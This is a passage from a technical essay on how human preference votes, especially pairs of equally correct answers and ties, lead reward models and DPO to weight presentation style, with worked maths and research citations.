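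The Arena and Compar:IA figures both pool pairs with two correct answers, one correct answer, or two wrong answers, as well as prompts that have no correct answer. Bold text could carry more weight when the two answers are equally correct, because correctness can't decide the choice, or less weight if responses with more bold text are more often correct.

ProofRank illustrates how much pooling can distort a style rating. When Petrov and colleagues dropped the requirement that both proofs be correct, the conciseness rating of GPT-5.6 Sol, the most accurate model, fell from 1944 to 1569 on a scale like the one used in chess. The same proofs were now also being compared with other models' wrong solutions, which were often short and simple because they skipped the difficult part.

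### The case for presentation as part of quality

The style effects in these votes would be harmless, or even welcome, if the favoured presentation made answers better. Sometimes it does, as when the worked steps in the long pencil solution help a child who is learning division. Presentation also affects how long an answer takes to check, so one valid proof may take an hour to verify and another ten minutes. Petrov and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro's correct solutions were on average 3.5 times as long as necessary, and that they often restated the goal and repeated the result before giving the final answer. A reader who prefers a tighter proof of the same result has a practical reason to, because it takes less time to check.

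Programmers have long treated presentation as part of code quality because someone will have to maintain the code. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) collects statements of this view from software research. It cites Buse and Weimer (2010), who describe a consensus that readability is essential to code quality but no consensus on what makes code readable, and a 2015 study of code reviews, which reports that most review comments have nothing to do with functional defects. *SWE-IF* (2025) tested 31 language models on whether their code worked and whether it followed non-functional instructions, such as requests for a certain style. The two scores combined predicted human preferences substantially better than either score alone.

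An apparent preference for length can also be a preference for information. Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to list the facts that a good answer to each Search Arena question should contain, about 12 per question, and to check which of them each response included. The response voters preferred had a clearly higher fact score in 54.7% of cases when it was the first response and 52.5% when it was the second. In some of the remaining cases, the scores were too close to count as different. Votes are therefore correlated with completeness to some extent, but a response with more facts is usually longer too.

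Experts can recognise merit even where no answer key exists. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used different prompts to have Claude Opus 4.6 write responses to 30 realistic legal tasks at three intended levels of quality. Practising lawyers made 1,530 comparisons and picked the response meant to be better about 67% of the time. When their choices were combined for each task, the resulting rankings closely matched the intended order, with an average rank correlation of 0.91, where 1 is a perfect match. Combining choices averages out individual noise but keeps any preference the lawyers share, so a shared liking for longer documents could produce the same pattern if the better responses were also longer. Judging the pairs again with the lengths inverted would test this directly.

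If style merely distorted the votes behind the Compar:IA ranking, adjusting for it should bring the ranking closer to independent measures of ability. Zilinskas and colleagues compared their rankings with outside benchmarks and found no evidence that it did. They recommend publishing the raw and adjusted rankings side by side. The test is weak because most benchmarks do not measure how useful an explanation is to a reader, so a ranking could get better or worse at reflecting that usefulness while staying equally close to the benchmarks.

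Not every stylistic preference is a preference for quality. Headings improve a long explanation but not a one-line answer. If judges reward headings in both, their preference is justified only for the long explanation.

### Right answers with wrong reasoning

Two solutions with the same correct answer can also differ in the quality of their reasoning, as when one contains two mistakes that cancel out. In *Weak-to-Strong Elicitation via Mismatched Wrong Drafts*, Deng (2026) examined 239 solutions with correct final answers to problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a school competition. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 independently graded the reasoning without knowing which model had written it, and agreed on 228 solutions. Another pass by Claude and a manual review settled the other 11.

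| Verdict on the reasoning | Solutions |
|---|---|
| Rigorous | 6 |
| Mostly valid, with harmless flaws | 2 |
| Wrong in a step that the answer depends on | 231 |

In one of the faulty solutions, a model adds 1/9, 1/18 and 1/18 and gets 7/18 instead of 2/9, but still reaches the correct final answer.

The 97% failure rate is far higher than one should expect in ordinary data. The models were small, and Deng chose problems that at least one of the compared models had failed in all 4,096 attempts. Every answer on this exam is a whole number from 0 to 999. A model guessing at random 4,096 times would be right about four times, so many of these solutions may be little more than lucky guesses.

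Petrov and colleagues provide a less extreme figure. They had GPT-5.4 judge the full reasoning in 200 random solutions from ProofRank. Checking only the final answer gave the same verdict just 73% of the time. A proof with a wrong final answer can hardly be valid, so most of the disagreements were presumably right answers with faulty or incomplete reasoning. Adding a check for gaps in the argument raised agreement to 91.5%.

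Even a moderate rate of unsound reasoning affects many pairs. Suppose 20% of the solutions with right answers are unsound, independently of one another. Then exactly one solution is unsound in 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 32% of the pairs in which both solutions pass an answer check. Choices in those pairs may reflect better reasoning rather than a preference for a style or method.

### Varying the presentation with the content held fixed

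To separate a shared liking for a style from merit, an experiment would have to vary the presentation and keep the content the same. It could start with solutions in which an expert has approved every step, then vary the amount of bold text, headings and lists without changing the sentences. Judges would see two versions of the same solution in random order and could declare a tie, and some would judge the same pairs again later. Because both versions contain the same reasoning, differences in soundness or completeness could not explain a consistent preference.

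Clarity could still explain the preference, so the experiment would also need to measure what readers gain. Other people could each read one version and then answer questions about it or solve a similar problem. If judges prefer the formatted version and its readers also do better, the formatting has merit, but if its readers do no better, judges simply like it. Another test would be to put the bold type on unimportant words. If judges still preferred the formatted version, clarity would be very unlikely to explain their choice.

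*What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) is one of the studies that come close to this design. Readers compared scientific texts with versions that a language model had been asked to improve. They tended to prefer the rewritten versions, most strongly for clarity and for how exciting they were to read, but they preferred the human original in a substantial share of cases. A rewrite can change the content as well as the wording, and how clear readers found a text may differ from how well they understood it.

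*Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) had people judge the same responses, word for word, as either text or speech. When both groups had a preference, however slight, they favoured the same response only 53% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. Agreement was higher among pairs with clear preferences. Two groups reading text would presumably also disagree on some pairs, so the disagreement can't all be attributed to the change of medium.

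Length is harder to vary on its own than formatting, because extra words usually add some content. To measure conciseness, Petrov and colleagues had a language model shorten each proof as far as possible without changing its logic, which succeeded in 94% of cases. Judges could compare original and shortened proofs produced this way, once an expert had confirmed that both versions make the same argument. Students and experts would need separate trials.

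## What the training loss learns from an equally correct pair

If annotators consistently favour headings when both answers are correct, training produces a reward for headings. That reward may still score a correct answer without headings above a wrong answer with them, depending on how annotators combine correctness with style. A reward with only two parts, one for correctness and one for style, is enough to work through the possibilities.

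### The gradient of a single pair

Let the reward of a response be

r = a·c + b·s

Here c is 1 if the response is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and s measures a feature of its style, such as the number of headings. Training adjusts the correctness weight a and the style weight b. The same analysis applies if s measures a feature of the response's method instead.

Write Δc and Δs for the chosen response's values minus the rejected one's. The reward gap is then a·Δc + b·Δs, and the loss is −log σ(gap), as before. The gradient gives the rate at which the loss changes with each weight:

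∂loss/∂a = −(1 − σ(gap))·Δc

∂loss/∂b = −(1 − σ(gap))·Δs

Each training step moves the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The factor 1 − σ(gap) is the probability, under the current reward, that the other response would win, so a surprising choice moves the weights more than an expected one.

In an equally correct pair, Δc is 0, so the gradient for the correctness weight is zero, whichever response wins and whatever the current weights are. The pair can change only the style weight, which rises if the more styled response wins and falls if it loses.

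Suppose the correctness weight is 2, the style weight is 0 and each step moves a weight by 0.1 times its gradient. The long pencil solution, with one more unit of style, beats the terse one. The reward gap is 0, the factor is 0.5, and the style weight rises to 0.05. Next, an answer of 32 beats an answer of 31 written in the same style. The gap is 2, the factor is 0.12, and the correctness weight rises to 2.012. The change from the equally correct pair is about four times as large as the change from the second pair. Once a reward separates right from wrong well, pairs with one correct answer have little further effect when that answer wins, but a high correctness weight does not reduce the effect of an equally correct pair.

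If the more styled answer wins 80% of equally correct pairs, and training uses no other pairs, the style weight settles at 1.39, because σ(1.39) = 0.8. At that point, the small increases from the frequent wins balance the larger decreases from the rarer losses.

DPO has the same gradient multiplied by β if the language model's implicit score has the same two parts. Real networks, however, have no separate setting for correctness. A training step changes parameters that may serve several purposes, so a step that raises the score for headings could also alter how the network detects errors. A two-part reward also leaves out the soundness of the reasoning.

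An experiment in *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) suggests that a model can learn more than style from equally correct pairs. The experiment used DPO to train the language model Nemotron-8B on pairs of mathematical solutions from the smaller Nemotron-4B. The model scored 56.72% in mathematics when trained on pairs of correct solutions, 57.26% when the chosen solution was correct and the rejected one wrong, and 56.63% when those labels were reversed. All three scores were higher than the model's score before training, which means that much of the improvement did not come from the correctness labels.

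### When annotators add up correctness and style

The best argument against a tilt starts from annotators who weigh correctness and style in the same way in every pair. Suppose their choices follow the Bradley–Terry model with a correctness weight of 3 and a style weight of 0.5, and that the responses in every pair differ by one unit of style. Their choices would then look like this:

| Pair | Winner | How often |
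|---|---|---|
| One correct, and it has more style | The correct answer | 97.1% |
| One correct, and it has less style | The correct answer | 92.4% |
| Both correct | The answer with more style | 62.2% |

With enough data, training recovers the weights 3 and 0.5 whether equally correct pairs make up 25% of the data or 90%. The average loss is the sum of the losses on the three kinds of pair, each multiplied by its share of the data. Each loss is lowest when the predicted win rate equals the real one. The weights 3 and 0.5 predict all three rates exactly, so they minimise every term, and they still minimise the sum when the shares change.

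Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) prove a general version of this for DPO in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*. A language model with a limited number of parameters can express only some rewards. From these, DPO selects the one whose predicted win rates are closest to the real ones, weighting each kind of pair by how often annotators compared it. If the model can express the annotators' true reward, DPO finds it regardless of the weights.

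A model is "well-specified" if some setting of its parameters matches the process that produced the data. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023) prove that ordinary maximum likelihood is as good as any method can be for such a model, up to a constant factor, even when the mix of inputs changes after training. Maximum likelihood is the principle behind the Bradley–Terry loss, and logistic regression is one of the paper's worked cases. A developer whose model is well-specified would therefore gain little by reweighting the pairs to match the mix expected in use.

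The mix does affect precision. With 10,000 pairs from the annotators above, raising the share of equally correct pairs from 25% to 90% reduces the standard error of the style weight from about 0.03 to 0.02. The standard error of the correctness weight rises from about 0.05 to 0.14, because only 1,000 one-correct pairs remain, but this is still small compared with a weight of 3. Adding equally correct pairs to an existing dataset, rather than replacing one-correct pairs with them, would make the style estimate more precise without making the correctness estimate less precise.

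The fitted reward still favours style, but only as much as the annotators did. In both cases, a correct answer counts as much as six units of style. The style-adjusted rankings of Arena and Compar:IA also assume that effects are additive.

### When annotators use style only to break ties

Annotators may instead look at correctness first and turn to style only when it doesn't separate the answers. The following example is constructed, with round numbers chosen to show the mechanism:

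- The two responses in every pair differ by one unit of style, and the more styled one is no more likely to be correct.
- In one-correct pairs, the correct answer wins 95% of the time, whether it has more style or less.
- In equally correct pairs, the more styled answer wins 80% of the time.

Fitting the two-part reward to unlimited data of this kind gives different weights for different mixes:

| Share of equally correct pairs | Correctness weight | Style weight | Style lead at which a wrong answer draws level | Chance of winning for a wrong answer three units ahead |
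|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3.24 | 0.85 | 3.8 units | 33% |
| 90% | 3.63 | 1.36 | 2.7 units | 61% |

If a wrong answer has three more units of style than a correct one, the correct answer scores higher by 3.24 − 3 × 0.85 = 0.69 in the first case. In the second, the wrong answer scores higher by 3 × 1.36 − 3.63 = 0.45. The annotators behave the same way in both cases, and only the mix of pairs differs. The ranking switches when equally correct pairs make up about half of the data.

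The weights change because no single setting fits both kinds of pair. The best style weight is 1.39 for equally correct pairs and zero for pairs with one correct answer, where style makes no difference. Training produces a style weight between the two, which moves toward 1.39 as equally correct pairs become more common. When they make up 25% of the data, the reward predicts that the more styled of two correct answers wins 70% of the time, well below the actual 80%. When they make up 90%, it predicts 79.5%.

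The correctness weight also rises, but only to offset the style weight's effect. A style weight makes the predicted probability of preferring the correct answer too high when that answer has more style and too low when it has less. Because the logistic curve flattens near 100%, the decrease is larger than the increase, and it takes a higher correctness weight to bring the average back to 95%.

A style lead of three units is outside the range of the training data, where no answer leads by more than one unit. Within that range, both rewards rank the correct answer higher in every pair with only one correct answer. When the correct answer is one unit behind in style, they predict that it wins 92% and 91% of the time, compared with an actual rate of 95%. The wrong ranking appears only if the effect of style keeps growing linearly beyond the leads that annotators judged, and a neural reward model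 might not extrapolate that way. But if it does, adding headings keeps raising the score, so reinforcement learning can push a language model outside the range.

### Could a more flexible reward avoid the compromise?

The Bradley–Terry model gives each response one score, which is used in every comparison. This limits how far a neural network can restrict the effect of style to comparisons between equally correct responses, even though it can represent far more than two weights.

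Suppose there are four answers: styled correct, plain correct, styled wrong and plain wrong. Suppose style also decides 80% of choices between two wrong answers. To match the annotators' choices, the scores must fall by 1.39 from the first answer to the second, 2.94 from the second to the third, and 1.39 from the third to the fourth. The styled correct answer must then score 5.72 above the plain wrong one, which predicts a win 99.7% of the time. But the annotators choose it only 95% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of 2.94. No four scores can match all of these rates, so a larger network would not fix the mismatch.

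If the data contain no pairs in which both answers are wrong, a flexible network can fit all the other comparisons exactly, but only by scoring the plain wrong answer 1.39 above the styled wrong one. Headings would then raise the score of a correct answer and lower the score of a wrong one, although no annotator expressed that preference.

The conflict comes from the 5% of one-correct pairs that annotators get wrong regardless of style. If they never erred, the correctness weight could grow without limit while the style weight settled at 1.39, and no style lead would let a wrong answer win. More frequent errors make the problem worse. In the checked Arena votes on mathematics described earlier, voters chose the only correct answer 74% of the time. Suppose the correct answer in the constructed example won 80% of one-correct pairs instead of 95%. A wrong answer would then match the correct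 one's score with a style lead of 3.4 units if equally correct pairs made up 25% of the data, and only 1.5 units if they made up 90%.

Gopalan and colleagues show how badly a frequent comparison can distort DPO when the model can't express the true reward. Their example has three responses with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1, and a policy with a single adjustable parameter. Raising the probability of the first response lowers that of the second, the best. If most comparisons are between the first and third responses, DPO raises the first to match those results and so makes the best response less likely. The average true reward falls below its level before training, even with unlimited data and annotators who follow the Bradley–Terry model perfectly. Real networks are much less constrained. Ge and colleagues argue that large modern models are expressive enough to be approximately well-specified,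 while Gopalan and colleagues consider misspecification the usual case. The four-answer example shows that expressive power does not rule out distortion when the annotators' choices don't correspond to any set of scores.

### Which description fits real annotators?

Annotation rules often treat style much like a tie-breaker. *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* lets annotators use style only to break ties, and they can apply this rule strictly because they see the reference answer. The guidelines for *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), an earlier dataset in the same series as HelpSteer3, are less strict. They list correctness before formatting and tell annotators to prefer the better-formatted response when the prompt requests no particular format. An annotator could treat this list as a strict order or weigh all of its items together.

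People who cannot verify an answer may not fit either description. If confident formatting makes a wrong answer look right, style also affects choices in pairs with only one correct answer, and adding the effects of correctness and style becomes a better approximation.

Data with correctness labels could show whether annotators add up correctness and style or use style only to break ties. If they add them up, the correct answer should win more often when it is also the more styled one, as in the first example (97.1% versus 92.4%). If they use style only to break ties, the two rates should be equal. Zilinskas and colleagues found a weaker association for bold text in longer conversations, which suggests that style does not carry the same weight in every pair. But their votes lack correctness labels, so they can't show whether style carries more weight when both answers are right.

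Even if each annotator adds up correctness and style consistently, a group with different tastes may not behave like a single consistent annotator. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that DPO's ranking can then depend on which responses the dataset includes. In one of its examples, doubling the frequency of a third response from 2% to 4% reversed the ranking of the other two, and unlimited data would not have prevented this. In another, users differed over the length of summaries, and DPO favoured medium-length ones that no group strongly preferred. Since judges disagree about how much explanation an answer needs, this problem could affect equally correct pairs even without any tie-breaking.

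### When style and quality go together

The analysis so far has treated style as independent of correctness, but in real data the two are often correlated, for example when stronger models both make fewer mistakes and use more headings. This case is analysed by Moya and colleagues, who call the features that make up quality "causal" and the others "spurious". Their policy is log-linear, meaning that the logarithm of a response's probability is a weighted sum of its features, up to a constant for each prompt. DPO is then logistic regression on the differences between the chosen and rejected responses' features, as in the two-part reward.

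Exact logistic regression has no general formula for its solution, so they add an assumption. Training must stay in a "local regime", where reward gaps are well below 1 in size. There, the logistic curve is nearly a straight line, σ(z) ≈ ½ + z/4, with an error below 0.02 for gaps of up to 1 and below 0.12 for gaps of up to 2. With one causal and one spurious feature, their solution for the change in the style weight reduces to

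b = (2/β) · (S_cc·m_s − S_cs·m_c) / (S_cc·S_ss − S_cs²)

Here m_c and m_s are the average differences in quality and style, chosen minus rejected. S_cc and S_ss are the averages of the squared differences, and S_cs is the average product of the two differences.

Their Theorem 4.1 states that the style weight is generally not zero if either of two conditions holds:

- **Mean bias.** Chosen responses have more or less of the style than rejected ones on average, so m_s is not zero.
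- **Correlation leakage.** Differences in style go along with differences in quality, so S_cs is not zero. This can give style a weight even when m_s is zero. If the correlation is positive, that weight is negative.

An equally correct pair that differs only in style adds to m_s and S_ss but not to the other three quantities, so its direct effect is mean bias. Moya and colleagues assume that changing only the spurious features does not change human preferences, which is false for annotators who decide such pairs on style. The formula still applies to these annotators because it depends only on the averages.

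In the constructed tie-breaking example, with β = 1, the formula gives a style weight of 1.2 times the share of equally correct pairs, or 0.30 at 25% and 1.08 at 90%. The exact weights are 0.85 and 1.36. The formula correctly predicts that the weight rises with the share, but its values are inaccurate because the reward gaps in pairs with one correct answer are between about 2 and 5, far too large for a local approximation.

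The word "generally" in the theorem excludes cases where the mean-bias and leakage terms cancel exactly. Mathematically, these are a vanishingly small fraction of possible cases, but they include an important one, where annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model on correctness alone. The data are then well-specified with a style weight of zero, and exact logistic regression recovers that zero even when style and correctness are strongly correlated. The theorem therefore does not show that a correlation between style and quality is enough to give style a lasting weight. Style does gain a lasting weight from choices that no reward based on correctness alone can reproduce, such as a consistent preference between two correct answers.

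Even in the exceptional case, training can pick up style temporarily. Every reward gap starts close to zero, so the first step moves each weight in proportion to the average difference in its feature between chosen and rejected answers. If correct answers tend to have more headings, chosen answers do too, and the weight on headings rises immediately. Moya and colleagues simulated annotators of this kind with five causal features, five spurious features and 10,000 pairs. The size of the spurious weights rose early and then drifted down, but after 15,000 steps it was still above the level the formula predicts. A developer who stops training early may therefore leave in some style preference that longer training would remove.

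### Why more data of the same kind does not help

A style weight does harm only if the relation between style and quality changes. Moya and colleagues show that, to a first approximation, the effect on performance is the product of β/2, the style weight, and the change in the average style difference between training and use. If longer answers are better in training and remain better in use, relying on length does little harm. If the correlation reverses, style reduces the average reward gap by as much as it previously increased it.

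Their Theorem 5.3 splits the resulting loss of performance into two parts. The first is the estimation error from a limited sample, which shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of pairs. The second is the difference between the reward that best fits the training data and the reward that would best fit the new conditions. Collecting more pairs from the same source cannot reduce the second part, because it only brings the model closer to the best fit for the training data. The proof assumes the local regime, bounded features and weights, and conditions of use that are not too different from those in training.

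The same reasoning applies to the constructed example, which already assumed unlimited data. Its style weight of 1.36 comes from the mix of pairs and the annotators' behaviour, so a larger sample with the same mix would estimate the same weight more precisely. Changing the mix helps. Moya and colleagues propose adding pairs of equal quality with random labels, a remedy they call tie training.

They also tested whether more data helps a neural network, where the linear theory does not strictly apply. Each artificial response had a hidden quality score that determined which of two responses should win. The network received ten noisy causal features, ten spurious ones and a single shortcut feature, after another network with fixed random weights had scrambled them together. The spurious features and the shortcut rose with quality in training but fell as quality rose in the adversarial test.

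Accuracy on the adversarial test stayed near 25% as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs. Guessing would have given 50%, so the network was mostly relying on the spurious features and choosing the wrong answer. In a related measurement, its accuracy was about 70 percentage points higher on pairs where the spurious features agreed with quality than on pairs where they disagreed.

This is strong evidence that more data of the same kind doesn't remove a shortcut, but the design made the shortcut unusually useful for predicting the training labels. The shortcut's noise had a standard deviation of 0.15, against 1.0 for each causal feature, so the shortcut predicted quality in training better than any causal feature did. The training pairs also weren't limited to answers of equal quality, so the experiment provides little evidence of how strong the effect would be with choices between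 two correct answers.

Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, found less uniform results in real language models. They trained Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters on pairs of right and wrong answers, and planted a spurious pattern in either 10% or 90% of the pairs. In one mathematical task, the correct solutions always contained words such as "number" or "in". After DPO, accuracy in mathematics was similar or slightly higher when the pattern was in 90% of pairs rather than 10%, apart from a modest drop when they restricted the training answers to numbers from 1 to 5. On questions about a document, DPO was less accurate than simple training on the correct answers in most tasks, at roughly 30–34% against 40–48% in some of them. When every chosen response was "no answer", a pattern in 90% of pairs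 caused a large drop.

These results show that a spurious correlation doesn't always make a model's own answers less accurate. The model may still have a nonzero style weight, because it can learn to write "number" in every solution and still do the arithmetic correctly. A direct test would have the trained model choose between a correct solution without the word and a wrong solution with it.

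## How training treats ties

The losses described so far require every comparison to have a winner, but annotators sometimes answer that neither response is better. A developer can force a choice, give each response half a win, discard the pair, or train with a statistical model in which a tie is a third possible outcome. The decision affects how strongly the reward favours style, because annotators are most likely to call a tie when the responses are equally correct.

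### The same judgments under each treatment

A constructed example shows how much the treatment can matter. Annotators who may declare ties judge equal numbers of two kinds of pair:

- **Both correct, one response with one more unit of style.** Out of 100 pairs, the more styled response wins 40, the plainer one wins 10, and 50 are ties.
- **One correct, both with the same style.** Out of 100 pairs, the correct response wins 85, the wrong one wins 5, and 10 are ties.

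The table gives the weights that the two-part reward learns from unlimited data of this kind. In the first row, annotators must pick a winner. When they would otherwise have called a tie, they choose by style, or at random if the styles match.

| Treatment of ties | Style weight | Correctness weight | Style lead at which a wrong answer draws level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice, settled by style | 2.20 | 2.20 | 1.0 units |
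| Discarded | 1.39 | 2.83 | 2.0 units |
| Forced choice, settled at random | 0.62 | 2.20 | 3.5 units |
| Half a win each | 0.62 | 2.20 | 3.5 units |
| Rao–Kupper tie model | 0.80 | 2.82 | 3.5 units |
| Davidson tie model | 1.16 | 4.17 | 3.6 units |

The last column allows comparison across methods, because the tie models need larger gaps to express the same win rates. Discarding ties gives style nearly twice the relative influence it has when a tie counts as half a win for each response. Half of the equally correct pairs ended in a tie, which is evidence that one unit of style often makes no difference to annotators, and discarding the ties removes that evidence.

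### Forcing a choice

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on a family of open models, describes a scale with four levels of preference, from "significantly better" to "marginally better". It has no tie option, so raters must choose one answer over the other.

Data processing can also force a choice after judging. UltraFeedback is a large preference dataset in which GPT-4 scored each response, and developers often train on a version that turns the scores into chosen and rejected responses. Guo, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *TODO*, found that the two scores were identical in 12.1% of the pairs in that version. In one such pair, both responses to a question about Ninette de Valois's profession correctly name ballet and the founding of the Royal Ballet, and both scored 8.5. They differ in word order, and only the chosen response includes a line stating 95% confidence. The labels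 on such pairs are mostly noise if an arbitrary rule picks the winners, but if the rule tends to favour one model's responses, training on them rewards that model's style.

The effect of forced choices on a reward depends on how annotators make them. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, assume that annotators who see a tie pick either response with equal probability. Under this assumption, forced choices shrink reward gaps but do not favour any style. The assumption fails if indifferent annotators choose the response with headings, as guidelines like those of *HelpSteer2-Preference* encourage. In the constructed example, switching from random to style-based choices cuts the value of a correct answer from 3.5 units of style to 1.0.

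### Half a win each

The earliest work on learning rewards from human comparisons with neural networks kept ties in the training data. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of video clips, one or two seconds long, of a simulated robot or a video game. People could prefer one clip, call the two equally good, or say they couldn't compare them. The researchers left out the pairs that people couldn't compare and recorded "equally good" as a probability of one half for each clip. In a footnote on experiments with computer-generated judgments, they say that ties still give the reward model significant information as long as they are not too common.

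OpenAI used the same method for text in WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that searched the web to answer questions. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) reports about 21,500 comparisons in which people rated one answer as better than, worse than or as good as the other. The team trained reward models on about 16,000 of these and treated each tie as a 50% label.

For a pair with reward gap g, a half-and-half label gives the loss

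loss = −½[log σ(g) + log σ(−g)]

The loss is lowest, at 0.69, when the gap is zero. Its derivative is

d(loss)/dg = ½ tanh(g/2)

Here tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, an S-shaped curve from −1 to 1. The derivative has the same sign as the gap, so each training step pulls the gap towards zero. The derivative is zero when the scores are equal, 0.23 at a gap of 1 and 0.48 at a gap of 4, and its size never exceeds 0.5.

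When two equally correct responses differ by one unit of style, the gap between them equals the style weight. Suppose that weight has reached 1.39. A win for the more styled response pushes it up with a force of 0.2, a win for the plainer one pushes it down with a force of 0.8, and a tie, labeled half-and-half, pushes it down with a force of 0.3. At this weight, one tie therefore more than offsets one win for the more styled response. When the weight is close to zero, a tie has almost no effect and a win for the more styled response has a force of 0.5, so ties limit a style preference but don't stop one from forming.

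A tie between two wrong answers has the same effect on the style weight as a tie between two correct ones, because correctness cancels there too. When an annotator misses an error and ties a correct answer with a wrong one, the tie does harm by lowering the correctness weight. In the constructed example, this is why the correctness weight is 2.20 when each tied response counts as half a win and 2.83 when ties are removed.

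In DPO, a gap of zero means that training has changed the probabilities of both responses by the same factor. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) point out in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* that an ideally trained model therefore keeps the reference copy's ratio between two tied responses. If the reference copy writes the long pencil solution four times as often as the terse one, ideal training on a tie between them preserves that ratio. The tie keeps preference training from adding a preference for either style, but any style habit from earlier training remains.

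On average, a half-and-half label has the same effect as picking the winner by coin flip, but without the noise of the flips. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, extend this to scales with any number of levels. Each label becomes a number between 0 and 1, with 0.5 for "same as". They assume only that the labels for a pair average out to the share of the population that prefers the first response. If 80% prefer it, for example, 60% of labels could be "better" and 40% "same as", since 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. Under this assumption, every scale gives the same expected loss, and they prove that finer scales reduce the error from a limited sample. In their experiments, finer scales gave more accurate reward models, and replacing some of the pairs that had a winner with tied ones also helped.

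Under this assumption, adding or removing the tie option does not change the average label. The assumption fails when annotators who are forced to choose do so by style. In the constructed example, the average label for the more styled response is 0.65 with a tie option and 0.90 without one. Training on the two scales therefore produces different rewards, and collecting more labels will not remove the difference.

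### Discarding the pair

Later developers mostly dropped ties. To train InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT, OpenAI had contractors rank between four and nine responses to each prompt and encouraged them to mark ties between responses of similar quality (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). The researchers then turned each ranking into pairs, up to 36 for nine responses, and dropped the ties before training the reward model.

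For both the reward model and DPO, Meta's Llama 3 team trained only on pairs in the top two levels, "significantly better" and "better", and discarded all pairs with similar responses, not just ties. Other teams exclude close pairs when they construct the data. According to Chen and colleagues, the developers of Qwen2 sampled several responses and used a reward model to pick the most and least preferred.

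Discarding ties removes more data as models improve. For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta collected over a million comparisons in 14 weekly batches, and the share that annotators rated "negligibly better" or "unsure" rose sharply over time. The report attributes this to better models, which increasingly gave annotators two equally good responses to choose between. This is expected on prompts with right answers, because a more accurate model more often produces two correct responses.

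A discarded pair has no direct effect on the model's weights, but discarding it leaves nothing to offset the style-based wins that remain. Dropping weak preferences as well, as Meta did, should remove many choices based on a slight liking for one presentation. It does not remove strong style preferences, such as the top grades that *HelpSteer3-Preference* allows for formatting.

### Modelling the tie

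Statisticians worked out how to include ties in comparisons decades before language models existed. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) traces the idea to Glenn and David, who added a threshold to a model closely related to the Bradley–Terry model in 1960. Rao and Kupper added one to the Bradley–Terry model itself in 1967, and Davidson proposed an alternative in 1970.

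Rao and Kupper reasoned that judges cannot perceive very small differences, so a judge declares a tie when the perceived difference falls below a threshold α:

P(A beats B) = σ(g − α)

P(tie) = (e^(2α) − 1) · σ(g − α) · σ(−g − α)

With α = 0, ties never happen and the Bradley–Terry model returns. A larger α means less discerning judges and more ties.

Davidson started from a different requirement. The odds of A beating B, once ties are set aside, should stay exactly as in the Bradley–Terry model. He also made the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two win probabilities (the square root of their product), so ties are most common between equals:

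P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−g) + 2ν · e^(−g/2))

P(tie) = 2ν · e^(−g/2) · P(A beats B)

The parameter ν sets how common ties are, and ν = 0 gives the Bradley–Terry model. Some papers, such as *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026), leave out the factor of 2, so their ν must be twice as large to give the same probabilities.

Chen and colleagues chose α = log 3 ≈ 1.10 and ν = 1, which make two responses with equal scores tie half the time. The formulas then give:

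| Model | A wins, gap 0.5 | Tie, gap 0.5 | B wins, gap 0.5 | A wins, gap 4 | Tie, gap 4 | B wins, gap 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 62.2% | – | 37.8% | 98.2% | – | 1.8% |
| Rao–Kupper | 35.5% | 47.7% | 16.8% | 94.8% | 4.6% | 0.6% |
| Davidson | 31.6% | 49.2% | 19.2% | 77.6% | 21.0% | 1.4% |

Davidson's model and Rao and Kupper's model give nearly the same probability of a tie when the gap between the two answers' scores is small. At a gap of 4, that probability is still about a fifth under Davidson's model, but about a twentieth under Rao and Kupper's.

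To train with either model, a developer replaces the usual loss with the negative log probability of the annotator's choice, which may be a tie. Tied pairs then pull the gap towards zero, as half-and-half labels do, but with different strength. At a gap of 1, the pull is 0.37 for Rao–Kupper, 0.23 for a half-and-half label and 0.12 for Davidson. Rao and Kupper's threshold also strengthens the push from wins, much as a margin would. At a gap of zero, that push is 0.75 instead of 0.5.

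Davidson's model with ν = 1 is half-and-half labelling on a different scale. Its win probability simplifies to σ(g/2)² and its tie probability to 2σ(g/2)σ(−g/2). Two independent judges who each see half the gap would give the same probabilities if their disagreements counted as ties. Apart from a constant, the loss is twice the half-and-half loss for a gap of g/2. Halving the gap in DPO is the same as halving β, so DPO with this version of Davidson's model at a given β matches DPO with half-and-half labels at β/2. Experiments with one are also evidence about the other.

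A single tie parameter may not fit all the data. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) found this for comparisons between chatbots and let the parameter vary with the pair being compared. In the constructed example, fitting the equally correct pairs alone gives a Rao–Kupper threshold of 1.30, and fitting the one-correct pairs alone gives 0.60. Fitting a shared threshold gives 1.13, which predicts too few ties for the equally correct pairs and too many for the one-correct pairs.

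The Rao–Kupper model also lets Liu, Ge and Zhu calculate what random forced choices do to a reward. If annotators follow the model but have to choose, and a developer fits the ordinary Bradley–Terry model to their choices, the learned gap is

g + log[(2θ + (1 + θ²)e^(−g)) / (1 + θ² + 2θ · e^(−g))], where θ = e^α

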